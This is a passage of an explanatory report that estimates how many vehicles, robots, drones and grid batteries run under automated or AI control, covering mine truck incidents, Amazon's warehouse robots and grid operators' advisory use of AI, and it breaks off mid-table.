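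A stopped autonomous truck can be dangerous to approach. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from Western Australia's mining regulator, DMIRS, describes a 2021 incident in which two trucks stopped after a communications trailer failed. Staff assumed the trucks had lost contact and sent two operators to drive them out. The trucks were still connected, but the system was holding them back with a "safety bubble" around nearby vehicles that had lost contact. When someone deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off to carry out their last command. One operator climbed into a cab and took over, and the other got out of the way.

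A driverless truck can detect an obstacle and still fail to stop in time. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* covers a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver aboard. A control room operator had told the truck to turn at a junction that was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, too late to avoid it. In another case, two driverless trucks collided in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar mine. A company spokesperson told Mining Technology that one had slid on the slick road.

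The water cart driver had minor injuries. Komatsu advertises no "system related" injuries, and Caterpillar advertises no reported injuries "resulting from the mining trucks operating autonomously". A collision that starts with a badly marked road could arguably fall outside either claim.

### What the mine counts include

GlobalData's worldwide count is the best available, and its last three July totals show where the growth has been. The 2024 and 2025 world totals come from *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026), and the figures for China in those years come from Mining Technology.

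| July | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

Of the 1,852 trucks added in the latest year, all but 99 were in China. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, since GlobalData's head of mining research referred in 2025 to the number "identified" in China. Still, growth has outpaced at least one forecast. In an article published in December 2026, Singh expects close to 5,000 trucks by 2030, but GlobalData's count had already passed that number in July.

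The main weakness of the count is that it includes "autonomous-ready" trucks. Caterpillar's *Cat® Minestar™ Command for Hauling Manages the Autonomous Ecosystem* (2024) explains that some trucks can leave the factory with part of the automation kit, to shorten installation later. Such a truck may have a driver in the cab for years. GlobalData's public summary doesn't separate these trucks from the ones already running driverless, so 5,684 is an upper limit on the number of driverless trucks GlobalData has identified.

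An official of the China National Coal Association told the state news agency Xinhua that the country's opencast coal mines had 88 autonomous vehicles in 2020 and over 4,000 five years later, according to *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. The later figure is higher than the total GlobalData found in all Chinese surface mines months afterward. The association may include other vehicles, or know of mines that GlobalData has missed. Its forecasts deserve less trust. In 2025, The Express Tribune reported that the association expected more than 5,000 trucks by the end of that year and 10,000 by 2026, but the 2025 total appears to have fallen short.

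Suppliers' totals are larger still because they are cumulative. CiDi, a Chinese supplier, had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August 2026, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*. The trade outlet Skillings cautions that nobody has independently checked how many of them are at work. Skillings also reports that EACON, another Chinese firm, claims more than 3,000 deliveries. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026. These three figures add up to more than GlobalData's world total, even without Caterpillar's trucks. However, some trucks may have been retired or not yet started work, and a truck from one firm that uses another's driving software could appear in both firms' totals. Epiroc's 3,900 "driverless machines" at the end of 2025 are a different category and can't simply be added to the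 haul trucks.

Tonnes moved are a better guide to how much work the trucks do, but these figures also come from the makers. Caterpillar reported 8.6 billion tonnes by September 2024. Komatsu has published several totals, which makes them possible to check against each other:

- Komatsu gave 7.5 billion tonnes by the end of February 2024.
- Komatsu (2024) gave more than 10 billion by 30 July 2024, growing by over 6 million a day.
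- Komatsu gave more than 11.5 billion in April 2026.

Five months at 6 million tonnes a day adds only about 0.9 billion tonnes, so the July 2024 total is inconsistent with the February one. The first and last figures are consistent with a rate of about 5 million tonnes a day, which suggests that the middle one is wrong. *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (The Construction Index, 2026) reports a company figure of more than 500 million tonnes for 78 converted trucks at a single site, Roy Hill in Australia, or over 6 million tonnes per truck.

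### Highway trucks

The Western Australian code defines an autonomous machine as one that does its task "within a set of defined operations" without human intervention. A mine truck can meet that definition by following an assigned route and stopping when something blocks it. Because a highway truck shares the road with the public, its software also has to recognise other vehicles, predict what they will do and choose when to brake or change lanes, and it relies on learned models for much of this.

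Outside mining, most of the figures below come from company or government statements from 2024 and 2025. They are good enough for order-of-magnitude estimates, and current numbers are probably higher.

Aurora, a US company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 and reported passing 100,000 driverless miles that October. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo's taxi fleet covered that distance about every four hours. Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, while maintaining that the software did all the driving. The miles count as automated driving, but the trucks had someone aboard for most of them.

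### Farm machines and spraying drones

The most widespread automation on farms is GPS guidance, which steers a tractor along a preset line while the farmer sits in the cab. US Department of Agriculture researchers reported in 2023 that farmers used it on more than half the acreage of several major crops, including corn and soybeans. Because the control is programmed and a person is aboard, this figure is little help in estimating how many machines AI could direct.

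Tractors with nobody aboard are much rarer, and no reliable worldwide count exists. Fields have some of the same advantages as mines, such as private land, known boundaries and few bystanders. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), developed with input from John Deere and other manufacturers, acknowledges the Western Australian mining code as a source.

Crop-spraying drones far outnumber mine trucks. DJI, the Chinese manufacturer, estimated that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use at the end of 2024, about 70 times GlobalData's count of mine trucks, though a drone carries tens of kilograms of liquid rather than hundreds of tonnes of rock. DJI knows how many drones it has sold, but it is harder to know how many are still in use.

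Most of these drones are autonomous only in that they follow a preset route, and their software decides very little about where to go or what to spray. An operator marks out the field, and the drone flies parallel lines across it, using sensors to hold its height and avoid obstacles. The operator stays nearby to refill the tank, change batteries and stop the flight if necessary.

### Delivery drones and pavement robots

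Delivery companies usually publish their cumulative deliveries, which measure a flow, and only sometimes the number of machines. Zipline, which started by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, passed one million deliveries in April 2024. Its aircraft mostly fly planned routes, and staff in a control centre watch several at a time. Onboard sensing helps the aircraft avoid others, but a person or a planning system has already set the destination and the general path.

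Starship Technologies runs small wheeled robots that carry food and groceries along pavements, many of them on university campuses. In October 2025 it reported about nine million deliveries and more than 2,700 robots. Pavement robots need more learned perception than most delivery drones because they have to get around pedestrians, dogs and parked bicycles. A remote worker can help when a robot gets stuck. Both companies' totals are unaudited, and a lifetime total can keep growing even while a service shrinks.

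### Military drones

Militaries use the word "drone" for aircraft that differ widely in how much a person controls and how much software does. In remote piloting, a person watches the video and steers throughout the flight. Most of the small attack drones in the war in Ukraine have worked this way, at least through 2025. Ukrainian officials put the country's output at well over a million drones in 2024, but that is a wartime production claim, and most of those drones don't belong in a count of machines under AI control.

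With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen. Image-tracking software then steers the drone towards it for the last and most dangerous stretch of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

Some weapons also select their targets. US Defense Department policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can do this without learned perception. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for radar transmissions, chooses among the sources using rules that engineers wrote, and dives at its target.

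No public count reliably shows how many drones have terminal guidance or can select their own targets. Counting airframes isn't enough, because a new module or software update can change a drone's capabilities, and an operator may choose the mode for each flight. Reports of use are also hard to verify. In 2021, UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but they offered little evidence on whether software had chosen any targets.

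The Pentagon plans to bring its drone efforts together under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, DefenseScoop reported in December 2026. That might eventually produce a single US inventory, but a total that mixed remotely piloted drones with self-targeting ones would be of little use for measuring AI control. Governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. If the experts agree on a definition, countries could at least report numbers for the same kinds of weapons.

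## Warehouse and factory robots

Robots in factories and warehouses far outnumber robotaxis and driverless mine trucks. The main source on them is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that has compiled robot statistics for three decades. Factories had 5 million industrial robots operating in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Amazon alone has more than a million robots in its warehouses.

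Most industrial robots probably repeat movements that engineers programmed, and most of Amazon's robots carry things to places that central software has chosen, so neither figure is a count of robots that AI controls.

### The federation's figures

| Machines | 2025 figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in operation | 5 million | Estimated stock |
| Industrial robots installed | Over 600,000 | Flow, from nearly all suppliers |
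| Professional service robots sold | Almost 250,000 | Flow, from a sample of suppliers |
| Transport and logistics robots (part of the row above) | 117,500 | Flow, from the same sample |
| Full-size humanoid robots sold | About 7,000 | Flow, from suppliers and national associations |

Installations of industrial robots rose 11% in 2025. China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world total, followed by the United States with almost 38,500 and Japan with about 36,200. China already had more than two million industrial robots in 2024, according to Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). IFR expects worldwide installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

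Professional service robots do jobs such as carrying goods, cleaning floors and guiding visitors. Their figures are much less complete. The total of 250,000 in IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) covers 238 suppliers and isn't scaled up to the whole industry, so it is best read as a minimum. A year earlier, IFR had invited more than 900 companies to take part in its survey. IFR strongly discourages comparing reports from different years, because the sample changes each time.

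The industrial and service totals overlap slightly, since an industrial-type arm doing service work appears in both. These totals barely overlap with vehicle counts, because IFR leaves out self-driving passenger vehicles, military machines and nearly all drones, but pavement delivery robots could be counted in both.

### Where the 5 million comes from

IFR estimates the number of robots in use from the annual installations or shipments that suppliers and national associations report, not from counts in factories. It adds up the figures for the last 12 years. *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's volume on industrial robots (Müller, 2025), explains that this method assumes every robot works for exactly 12 years and then leaves service immediately. Japan is the only exception, because its own robot association calculates the country's stock.

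The stock was 4,664,000 robots at the end of 2024 and grew by 9%, or about 420,000, over the next year. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in that year. The difference of about 180,000 is the robots from 2013, which were removed from the count under the rule whether or not they had stopped working.

A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average working life might be closer to 15 years, which would add three more years of installations to the stock. If installations in 2011 and 2012 were similar to those in 2013, the total would rise by about half a million, or 10%. But Müller expects recent low-cost robots to last less than five years, which would make the true stock smaller. The 5 million figure gives the right order of magnitude, but a different assumed lifespan could change it by a few hundred thousand.

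### Why it is not a count of AI

IFR defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that can be programmed in at least three axes, or directions of movement. "Automatically controlled" means the robot follows a task program, a set of instructions for its motions and related functions. "Reprogrammable" means engineers can change those motions without altering the mechanism.

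This definition can cover both an arm that finds objects with a trained vision model and one that repeats a programmed path. IFR breaks its data down by robot type, country, industry and application, but none of these categories separates learned from programmed control. One reason to think most robots in the stock use programmed control is that the stock includes arms factories bought long before learned picking was common.

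The definition matters for what AI could do later, because every robot in the count can run a new program without a mechanical change. But an arm that has always worked without sensing its surroundings would need cameras or other sensors before a learned model could do much with it, and someone would have to connect the model to the arm's controller.

### A welding arm and a picking arm

A typical programmed welding arm works like this:

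1. An engineer guides the arm along a seam, or traces the path in a simulation, and stores a series of points. The program also sets the arm's speed and where the torch turns on and off.
2. On the production line, a clamp holds each new part in the same position.
3. A signal from the line starts the program, and the arm moves through the stored points. Control loops at the joints correct small deviations from the path.
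4. The arm returns to its starting position and signals that the line can move on.

If a clamp holds a part two centimetres out of place, a welding robot that can't sense the seam will weld two centimetres away from it. Some welding robots use sensors to follow the seam and correct for this, often by a rule that engineers wrote.

Amazon's Robin arm has a job that no stored path could handle. It takes packages from a jumbled pile on a conveyor belt and puts them one at a time on mobile robots for sorting. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe the cycle:

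1. The belt stops with a pile in reach, and the system takes colour and depth images.
2. A neural network outlines each package and predicts its material.
3. The system generates possible grasps. Each one consists of a contact point, an angle for the tool and a choice of which of its eight suction cups to switch on.
4. A second model estimates each grasp's chance of success. It uses features such as the package's height, how flat its surface is and how many cups would be active.
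5. The software ranks the grasps and checks them in order for reach and collisions. The arm carries out the first one that passes.
6. If the pick succeeds, Robin scans the package and places it on a mobile robot. The cycle then starts again with the changed pile.

Trained models carry out steps 2 and 4, and the rest is mostly conventional engineering. Robin selects which package to lift and how to hold it, but not where the package goes. Its arm reaches about 1.8 metres and can carry 35 kg.

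The model in step 4 is fairly simple and combines many small decision trees. Amazon trained it on about 395,000 past picks and over-represented failures so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Engineers can see which features led to a prediction, so they can work out why a pick failed. A neural network that judged grasps from colour images alone did much worse.

### What learning added to Robin

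Amazon's researchers compared six ways of ranking grasps on the working fleet, with about 1.16 million picks each. The best of the older methods used hand-written rules, which favoured packages with nothing on top and grasps near the centre. It succeeded 92.28% of the time, compared with 93.73% for the best learned method.

| Ranking method | Picks | Failed picks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
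| Best hand-written rules | 1,158,353 | 89,378 | 92.28% |
| Same rules, with learned estimates to break ties | 1,156,697 | 83,535 | 92.78% |
| Learned estimates throughout | 1,160,005 | 72,789 | 93.73% |

The difference of 1.45 percentage points means about 19% fewer failures. Robin handled up to 5 million packages a day during the study, and at that volume the learned method would prevent about 72,000 failed picks daily. Amazon ran the trial on its own machines, but the side-by-side design and large samples make the result convincing.

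A single success rate for Robin would be misleading. Li and colleagues also report rates of 96.20% in a smaller comparison and 98% in production, for closely related versions of the method. Conditions varied between these tests, including how far from the centre of a package the arm could pick.

The trial also shows that a label like "AI-controlled" may reveal little about what a machine can do. Robin already succeeded on more than nine in ten picks with hand-written ranking rules, though it used a neural network to find the packages. Replacing the rules in one layer with learning made the arm somewhat more reliable. Amazon has since extended learning to the grasps themselves. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tests a method that adjusts grasps before the arm moves. A more ambitious approach uses one model to turn images and words into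 motion, as in the packaging trial in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026).

### Surveys of firms

No published figure gives the share of the world's industrial robots under learned control. The closest official statistic comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which asks firms about several kinds of AI. One item, reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, covers technologies "enabling physical movement of machines via autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings". Its examples are autonomous robots, self-driving vehicles and autonomous drones.

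TechRound reported that only 0.9% of EU firms used AI of this kind, based on figures that match Eurostat's 2023 survey. About 8% of firms used any AI at the time, so roughly 11% of AI-using firms applied it to moving machines. Spain's statistics office, INE, gives a figure of 12.29%, but that appears to be a share of the firms that use AI. If so, the Spanish and EU results are similar.

The 0.9% is probably out of date. By 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*. However, much of this use seems to involve language and media. Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* lists the leading uses as analysing text (11.8% of firms), generating images, video and sound (9.5%), and generating text or speech (8.8%). The overall growth is therefore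 a poor guide to how many more firms let AI move machines.

The survey counts firms, so even a current figure couldn't be converted into a number of robots. A farm business with one autonomous drone adds as much to the total as a retailer with thousands of warehouse robots. The survey's wording also doesn't require learned control, so a firm could reasonably answer yes for a vehicle that avoids obstacles by fixed rules.

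### Amazon's million robots

Amazon is the best-documented case, although most of the documents are its own. It entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems for about $775 million. Kiva automated warehouses with a low robot that drives under a set of shelves, called a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker. The worker takes out the item, so the robot doesn't need to grasp anything.

In an October 2026 interview with Ars Technica, Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, said that the company had more than a million robots, most of them still used for moving and transport. Only thousands were arms that handle products or packages. The Chinese business site Huxiu relayed the interview in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Even 10,000 arms would be only 1% of Amazon's fleet and 0.2% of the world's 5 million industrial robots, but Amazon expected the number of arms to more than double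 during 2026.

| Robot | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hercules | Carries pods across a restricted floor |
| Proteus | Moves wheeled carts through areas that people also use |
| Robin | Picks packages from a pile and places them on mobile robots |
| Cardinal | Sorts packages of up to 50 pounds into carts |
| Sparrow | Moves individual products between containers |
| Vulcan | Puts items into crowded pods and takes them out |

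Amazon's Hercules robot makes few decisions. According to BTW Media's review of the public evidence on Amazon's fleet, it takes overall direction from central planning software and finds its position from markers on the floor. Its camera distinguishes people, pods and other robots. This setup is much like a driverless mine truck's. A Hercules can lift more than half a tonne, but it operates on a floor that Amazon built for it. Some newer machines take instructions in a different form. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts.

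Amazon says that robots play a role in completing 75% of its customer orders. The figure includes orders where a robot brought the pod and a person picked, checked and packed the item.

The number of robots that one command could reach is harder to establish. Amazon's robots work in more than 300 facilities, an average of at most about 3,300 per facility. Each floor coordinates its own fleet, which suggests that a faulty routing decision would normally stay within one building. A faulty software update could spread further. BTW Media notes that Amazon hasn't published enough about its systems to show which control loops depend on its cloud services.

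A single broken robot can also delay warehouse staff. A 2019 MIT project with Amazon found that when a robot fails or runs over a fallen product, employees may have to close off an area much larger than the site of the problem before they can safely enter. This can block busy lanes and leave workers elsewhere waiting for pods.

Announcements don't reliably show which systems are in use. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) described Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robot arms that Amazon was testing in South Carolina. Four months later, Amazon added a note to the article saying it no longer used Blue Jay. Project Eluna, from the same announcement, is an example of advisory use, as it recommends actions to floor managers, such as where to move staff to avoid a bottleneck.

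### Whether the federation counts Amazon's machines

Amazon's robot arms are probably among the 5 million. Robin uses an arm from the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, so IFR should learn of it from the supplier.

IFR classes mobile robots as service robots and asks suppliers how many they sold (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*, companion volume on service robots). Amazon builds its own mobile robots and is its own main customer, so most of them never go through an ordinary sale. IFR keeps each company's data confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Amazon reports them anyway.

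The totals suggest that IFR's sample doesn't include Amazon's robots. Amazon had more than 520,000 mobile drive units by 2022 and passed a million robots of all kinds in mid-2025, an increase of roughly 160,000 a year, not counting replacements for worn-out machines. The suppliers in IFR's sample sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025 and, going by the growth rate, about 97,000 in 2024. Amazon's additions alone would have exceeded the category's total sales in either year.

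The count also depends on how a robot is defined. Under the international standard that IFR follows, a vehicle on a predetermined path set by markers or external commands is an automated guided vehicle, not a robot. Amazon calls Hercules a robot, but it relies on floor markers and a central planner, so it might not qualify under a strict reading of the standard. IFR's statistics may therefore omit almost all of Amazon's robot fleet.

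### DeepFleet

In mid-2025, Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating its mobile robots. Robotics & Automation News reported that Amazon expected the model to improve the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon just deployed its one millionth robot in its warehouses* (2025) describes this as a 10% improvement in travel time. The figure comes from Amazon, and the technical paper does not test it.

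*DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, examines how well four foundation models predict the movement of warehouse robots. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to particular uses. DeepFleet's models learn by predicting what the robots will do next, such as drive forward, turn, pick up a load or wait, much as a language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words.

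The training data came from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses, and included their positions, directions, goals and loads. The four designs use this information in different ways:

- The robot-centric model looks at one robot and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots, and predicts that robot's next action.
- The robot-floor model combines each robot's recent history with a picture of the whole floor.
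- The image-floor model treats the floor like a video, in which every location is a pixel.
- The graph-floor model represents the floor as a network of locations and passes information between connected points.

Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of training. Each model predicted 60 seconds of movement, which the researchers compared with what the robots actually did.

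| Design | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Average position error | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a trip takes 50 seconds but would take 40 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. A model with an error of 3.4% would predict a delay of about 19.3% or 20.7%, while one with an error of 186.6% would predict about 57%. The image-floor model predicted that robots would jump large distances from one second to the next, so its predictions would be little use for managing traffic.

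The two most promising designs were the smallest. Both build up a view of the floor from local interactions, and the researchers concluded that giving every robot information about the whole floor uses a model's capacity inefficiently. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models differed in size and training data. The robot-floor model, which had the least data, was the best at predicting when robots would load and unload.

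Amazon has much more data to train on. A fleet of a million robots working at once would produce 5 million robot-hours in five hours.

The paper presents congestion forecasts, route planning and rescheduling as intended uses. It does not compare warehouses with and without DeepFleet, so it can't confirm the 10%. Amazon may well have the evidence but hasn't published it. Whether the model is actually used in these ways matters for counting, because a model that forecasts traffic controls nothing until planners connect its output to the robots' routes. Once they do, one learned model could influence hundreds of thousands of machines whose individual movements remain simple and programmed.

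### Vulcan's two success rates

Vulcan's task is harder than Robin's because it has to find a particular product in a crowded fabric compartment and pull it out past elastic bands without dragging other items along. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) reports on a trial at one station in a working warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025. The station ran for about six hours each weekday and handled more than 12,000 requests.

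Selection starts before a pod reaches the robot. Cameras elsewhere in the warehouse photograph the compartments, and trained models assess whether an item is identifiable, unobstructed, free to move and suitable for suction. Requests for items that fail go to human pickers. At the robot's station, one arm holds the bands open while another finds the item and pulls it onto a conveyor. A camera tracks the item throughout, so the arm can try again if the item slips.

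From January to March 2025, the requests went as follows:

| Stage | Requests remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse assigns the request to Vulcan | 6,561 | – |
| Vulcan tries to open the bands | 6,496 | 65 |
| The bands open | 6,403 | 93 |
| Vulcan finds an acceptable pick and tries it | 5,157 | 1,246 |
| Vulcan extracts the item | 4,690 | 467 |

Vulcan therefore completed 90.9% of the extractions it attempted, but fulfilled only 71.5% of the requests it received. The higher figure measures how reliable the arm is once it acts, but 71.5% is more useful for estimating how much work the robot takes over from people.

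Most of the difference comes from the 1,246 requests that Vulcan didn't attempt because the software couldn't identify the item confidently, found no collision-free grasp, or determined that other items were in the way. Skipping a request is often better than breaking a product. But the software then sends the request to a manual station, and a mobile robot has to move the pod again. The researchers warn that these extra trips could add to congestion.

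Even the 71.5% completion rate comes from a favourable selection of requests, because a filter kept the hardest ones from reaching the station. Before the researchers introduced the filter, planning failed for more than 60% of requests. They say the system can handle up to 80% of customer requests. If the filter let through 80% and Vulcan completed 71.5% of those, Vulcan would fulfil about 57% of all requests.

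Attempts most often failed because the item stayed in the compartment, which happened 308 times. The arm pulled out more than one item in 121 cases and damaged something in seven. Tracking the item during the pick saved 243 attempts and raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

A sister system does the reverse and puts items into pods. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500,000 items stowed and human-level speeds, though in March 2025 the robots averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor and a design target of 300. These trials are well over a year old, so current versions may do better. Dresser expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027.

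### What humanoids do now

Humanoid robots get far more attention than other robots sold in such small numbers. About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, equal to about 1% of the industrial robots installed that year. IFR counts a humanoid as full-size if it is taller than 140 cm. It must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The tally excludes consumer and military models.

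Many of these machines weren't doing productive work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies that use the robots to generate data for improving AI models had bought many of them. Carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". This seems to conflict with IFR's press release, which describes the 7,000 as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment. Perhaps the release refers to the uses manufacturers intended, while Bieller was describing what buyers did with the robots.

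People also operate many humanoids remotely. IFR says that most current applications "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation", but it gives no percentage, and no reliable industry-wide figure exists. This makes it hard to say how many of the 7,000 belong in a count of machines under AI control. Under the standard that IFR follows, a remotely operated manipulator isn't a robot. The same humanoid could sometimes move under its own software and sometimes copy a remote worker's hand movements, and sales figures don't distinguish between the two uses.

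Some people in the industry doubt that factories and warehouses need human-shaped robots. Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, told AFP in November 2025 that humanoids were "a bit of doing technology for technology's sake", Space Daily reported. He would start from the problem and choose a form to suit the function. Amazon has an interest in defending the million wheeled robots and arms it already owns, but that fleet is good evidence for his view.

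Forecasters expect rapid growth anyway. Bank of America's research arm forecasts shipments of 90,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about 13 times IFR's figure for 2025, and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2030 forecast is higher than the 806,000 industrial robots that IFR expects factories to install in 2029.

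## Power grids, batteries and flexible demand

Electricity grids have long been automated, but most of the software that balances them is not AI. Grid operators use learned models mainly for forecasts and advice. Companies that trade with large batteries go further and often let their software charge and discharge the batteries without a person approving each command. Some coordinate several gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

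### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little energy in its wires and generators, so supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. The frequency of the current shows how well they match. It should be 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and China. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. Several layers of control hold it steady:

| Timescale | Task | What does the work | Where learned models come in |
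|---|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Generators and batteries react to the frequency they measure | Fixed rules | Hardly at all |
| Every few seconds | A central signal corrects the remaining error | Fixed rules | Hardly at all |
| About every five minutes | Dispatch sets each plant's output | Conventional optimisation, which operators can override | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine |
| The day before | The schedule settles which plants will run | Conventional optimisation, using companies' bids | Forecasts, and software that writes the bids |
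| When something goes wrong | Operators reroute power or cut demand | People, after automatic relays have isolated the fault | Warnings and suggested plans |

The fastest layer of control uses simple arithmetic. Under a common rule, a plant raises its output in proportion to the fall in grid frequency, and a 5% fall would call for an increase equal to its full capacity. On a 60 Hz grid, 5% is 3 Hz, so if the frequency drops by 0.06 Hz, a 500 MW plant with spare capacity adds 500 × 0.06 / 3 = 10 MW.

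This response leaves some error, as the cruise control did when it settled at 64.4 mph. A central computer measures the remaining error and sends a regulation signal to selected plants and batteries every few seconds. Like the integral term in a PID controller, the computer keeps adjusting them until the error is gone.

Dispatch is an optimisation problem. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW, and two plants can each supply 600 MW, one at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the other at $50. The cheapest solution is to take 600 MW from the first and 400 MW from the second. If the line from the cheaper plant can carry only 500 MW, each plant must supply 500 MW, which costs $3,000 an hour more. Real grids have thousands of such limits, but standard solvers handle them without machine learning. Texas expanded its optimisation in December 2025, when a new market design began to choose energy and reserves together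 in real time and to model batteries more fully. GridBeyond, which runs batteries for their owners, was among the firms that had to adapt.

Some plants take hours to start, so the operator plans a day ahead using forecasts. On an ordinary day, learned models have the most influence at this stage. If a model predicts 3 GW of wind and only 2 GW arrives, the schedule is 1 GW short, and the faster layers have to make up the difference.

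### AI in control rooms

Grid operators say fairly openly that they want to use AI but don't want it in charge. PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 US states, held a meeting on the subject in October 2026. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Khan listed possible uses including forecasting, planning outages, assessing the health of transformers and training operators. PJM already has a tool, built with Google's Tapestry project, that checks the paperwork of companies that want to connect new power plants.

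ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes a similar division of work. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers learned forecasts and advisory "decision support" systems, which give operators recommendations in critical moments. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also paying for tools to support operators in real time.

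AI advice could be very useful in a grid control room. Kroposki (2025), of a US national laboratory, points out in the slides *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that even ordinary weather can set off a large number of alarms. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on AI in 2022 partly because operators were facing too much data. A model that can't open a switch may still strongly influence what the operator does next by picking out the few alarms that matter.

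European operators have gone somewhat further towards letting software plan the switching itself. Switching connects or disconnects lines at substations, which reroutes power and can relieve an overloaded line without changing any plant's output. The number of combinations is enormous, so people tend to rely on a few they know. France's operator, RTE, has run competitions in which reinforcement-learning agents do the switching on simulated grids. TenneT, the Dutch operator, has developed a tool that proposes switching plans for the next day, and staff choose among them. The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk and will require that people can oversee and override them.

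AI control of the grid is harder to judge from outside in China. A 2025 government plan for AI in the energy industry calls for specialised large models in grid work, and both of the country's big grid companies have built them. But a plan to use a model in dispatch doesn't show whether the model sends commands or drafts them for a dispatcher.

None of these public statements describes a learned model with closed-loop control of a transmission grid. One reason is that someone has to be responsible for control room decisions. In North America, that is an operator certified by NERC, the body that sets reliability standards, and the operator has to be able to account for a decision afterwards. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The article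 reports that uneven outputs also hold back wider use.

Advisory use also has risks. A New York audit of utilities' AI, included in Utility Dive's collection of recent coverage, *AI in the Power Sector*, warned of a "growing dependency". An operator who has followed good recommendations for two years may be slow to notice a bad one.

### From a price forecast to a command

A grid battery earns much of its money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Prices in eastern Australia's market change every five minutes, too often for a person to handle well around the clock, so owners there use bidding software known as autobidders. Modo Energy's *Battery energy storage autobidders in the NEM, and how to contact them* lists nine suppliers. The products differ, but a typical cycle goes like this:

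1. A forecasting model predicts prices over the coming hours.
2. An optimiser finds the most profitable schedule that the battery can follow. It takes into account how full the battery is, the energy lost in storage, the limits in the warranty and the market's rules.
3. The software turns the schedule into bids, which are offers to buy or sell certain amounts at certain prices.
4. The market operator's own optimiser accepts the bids it needs and sends the battery a target output.
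5. A controller at the site adjusts the power electronics to meet the target. Five minutes later, the cycle repeats.

Suppose a battery can deliver 100 MW for two hours and gives back 85% of the energy it takes in. Filling it takes about 235 MWh, which costs roughly $7,060 at a midday price of $30. The model then forecasts these evening prices:

| Hour starting | Forecast price per MWh | First plan | Plan if the 5 pm forecast rises to $160 |
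|---|---|---|---|
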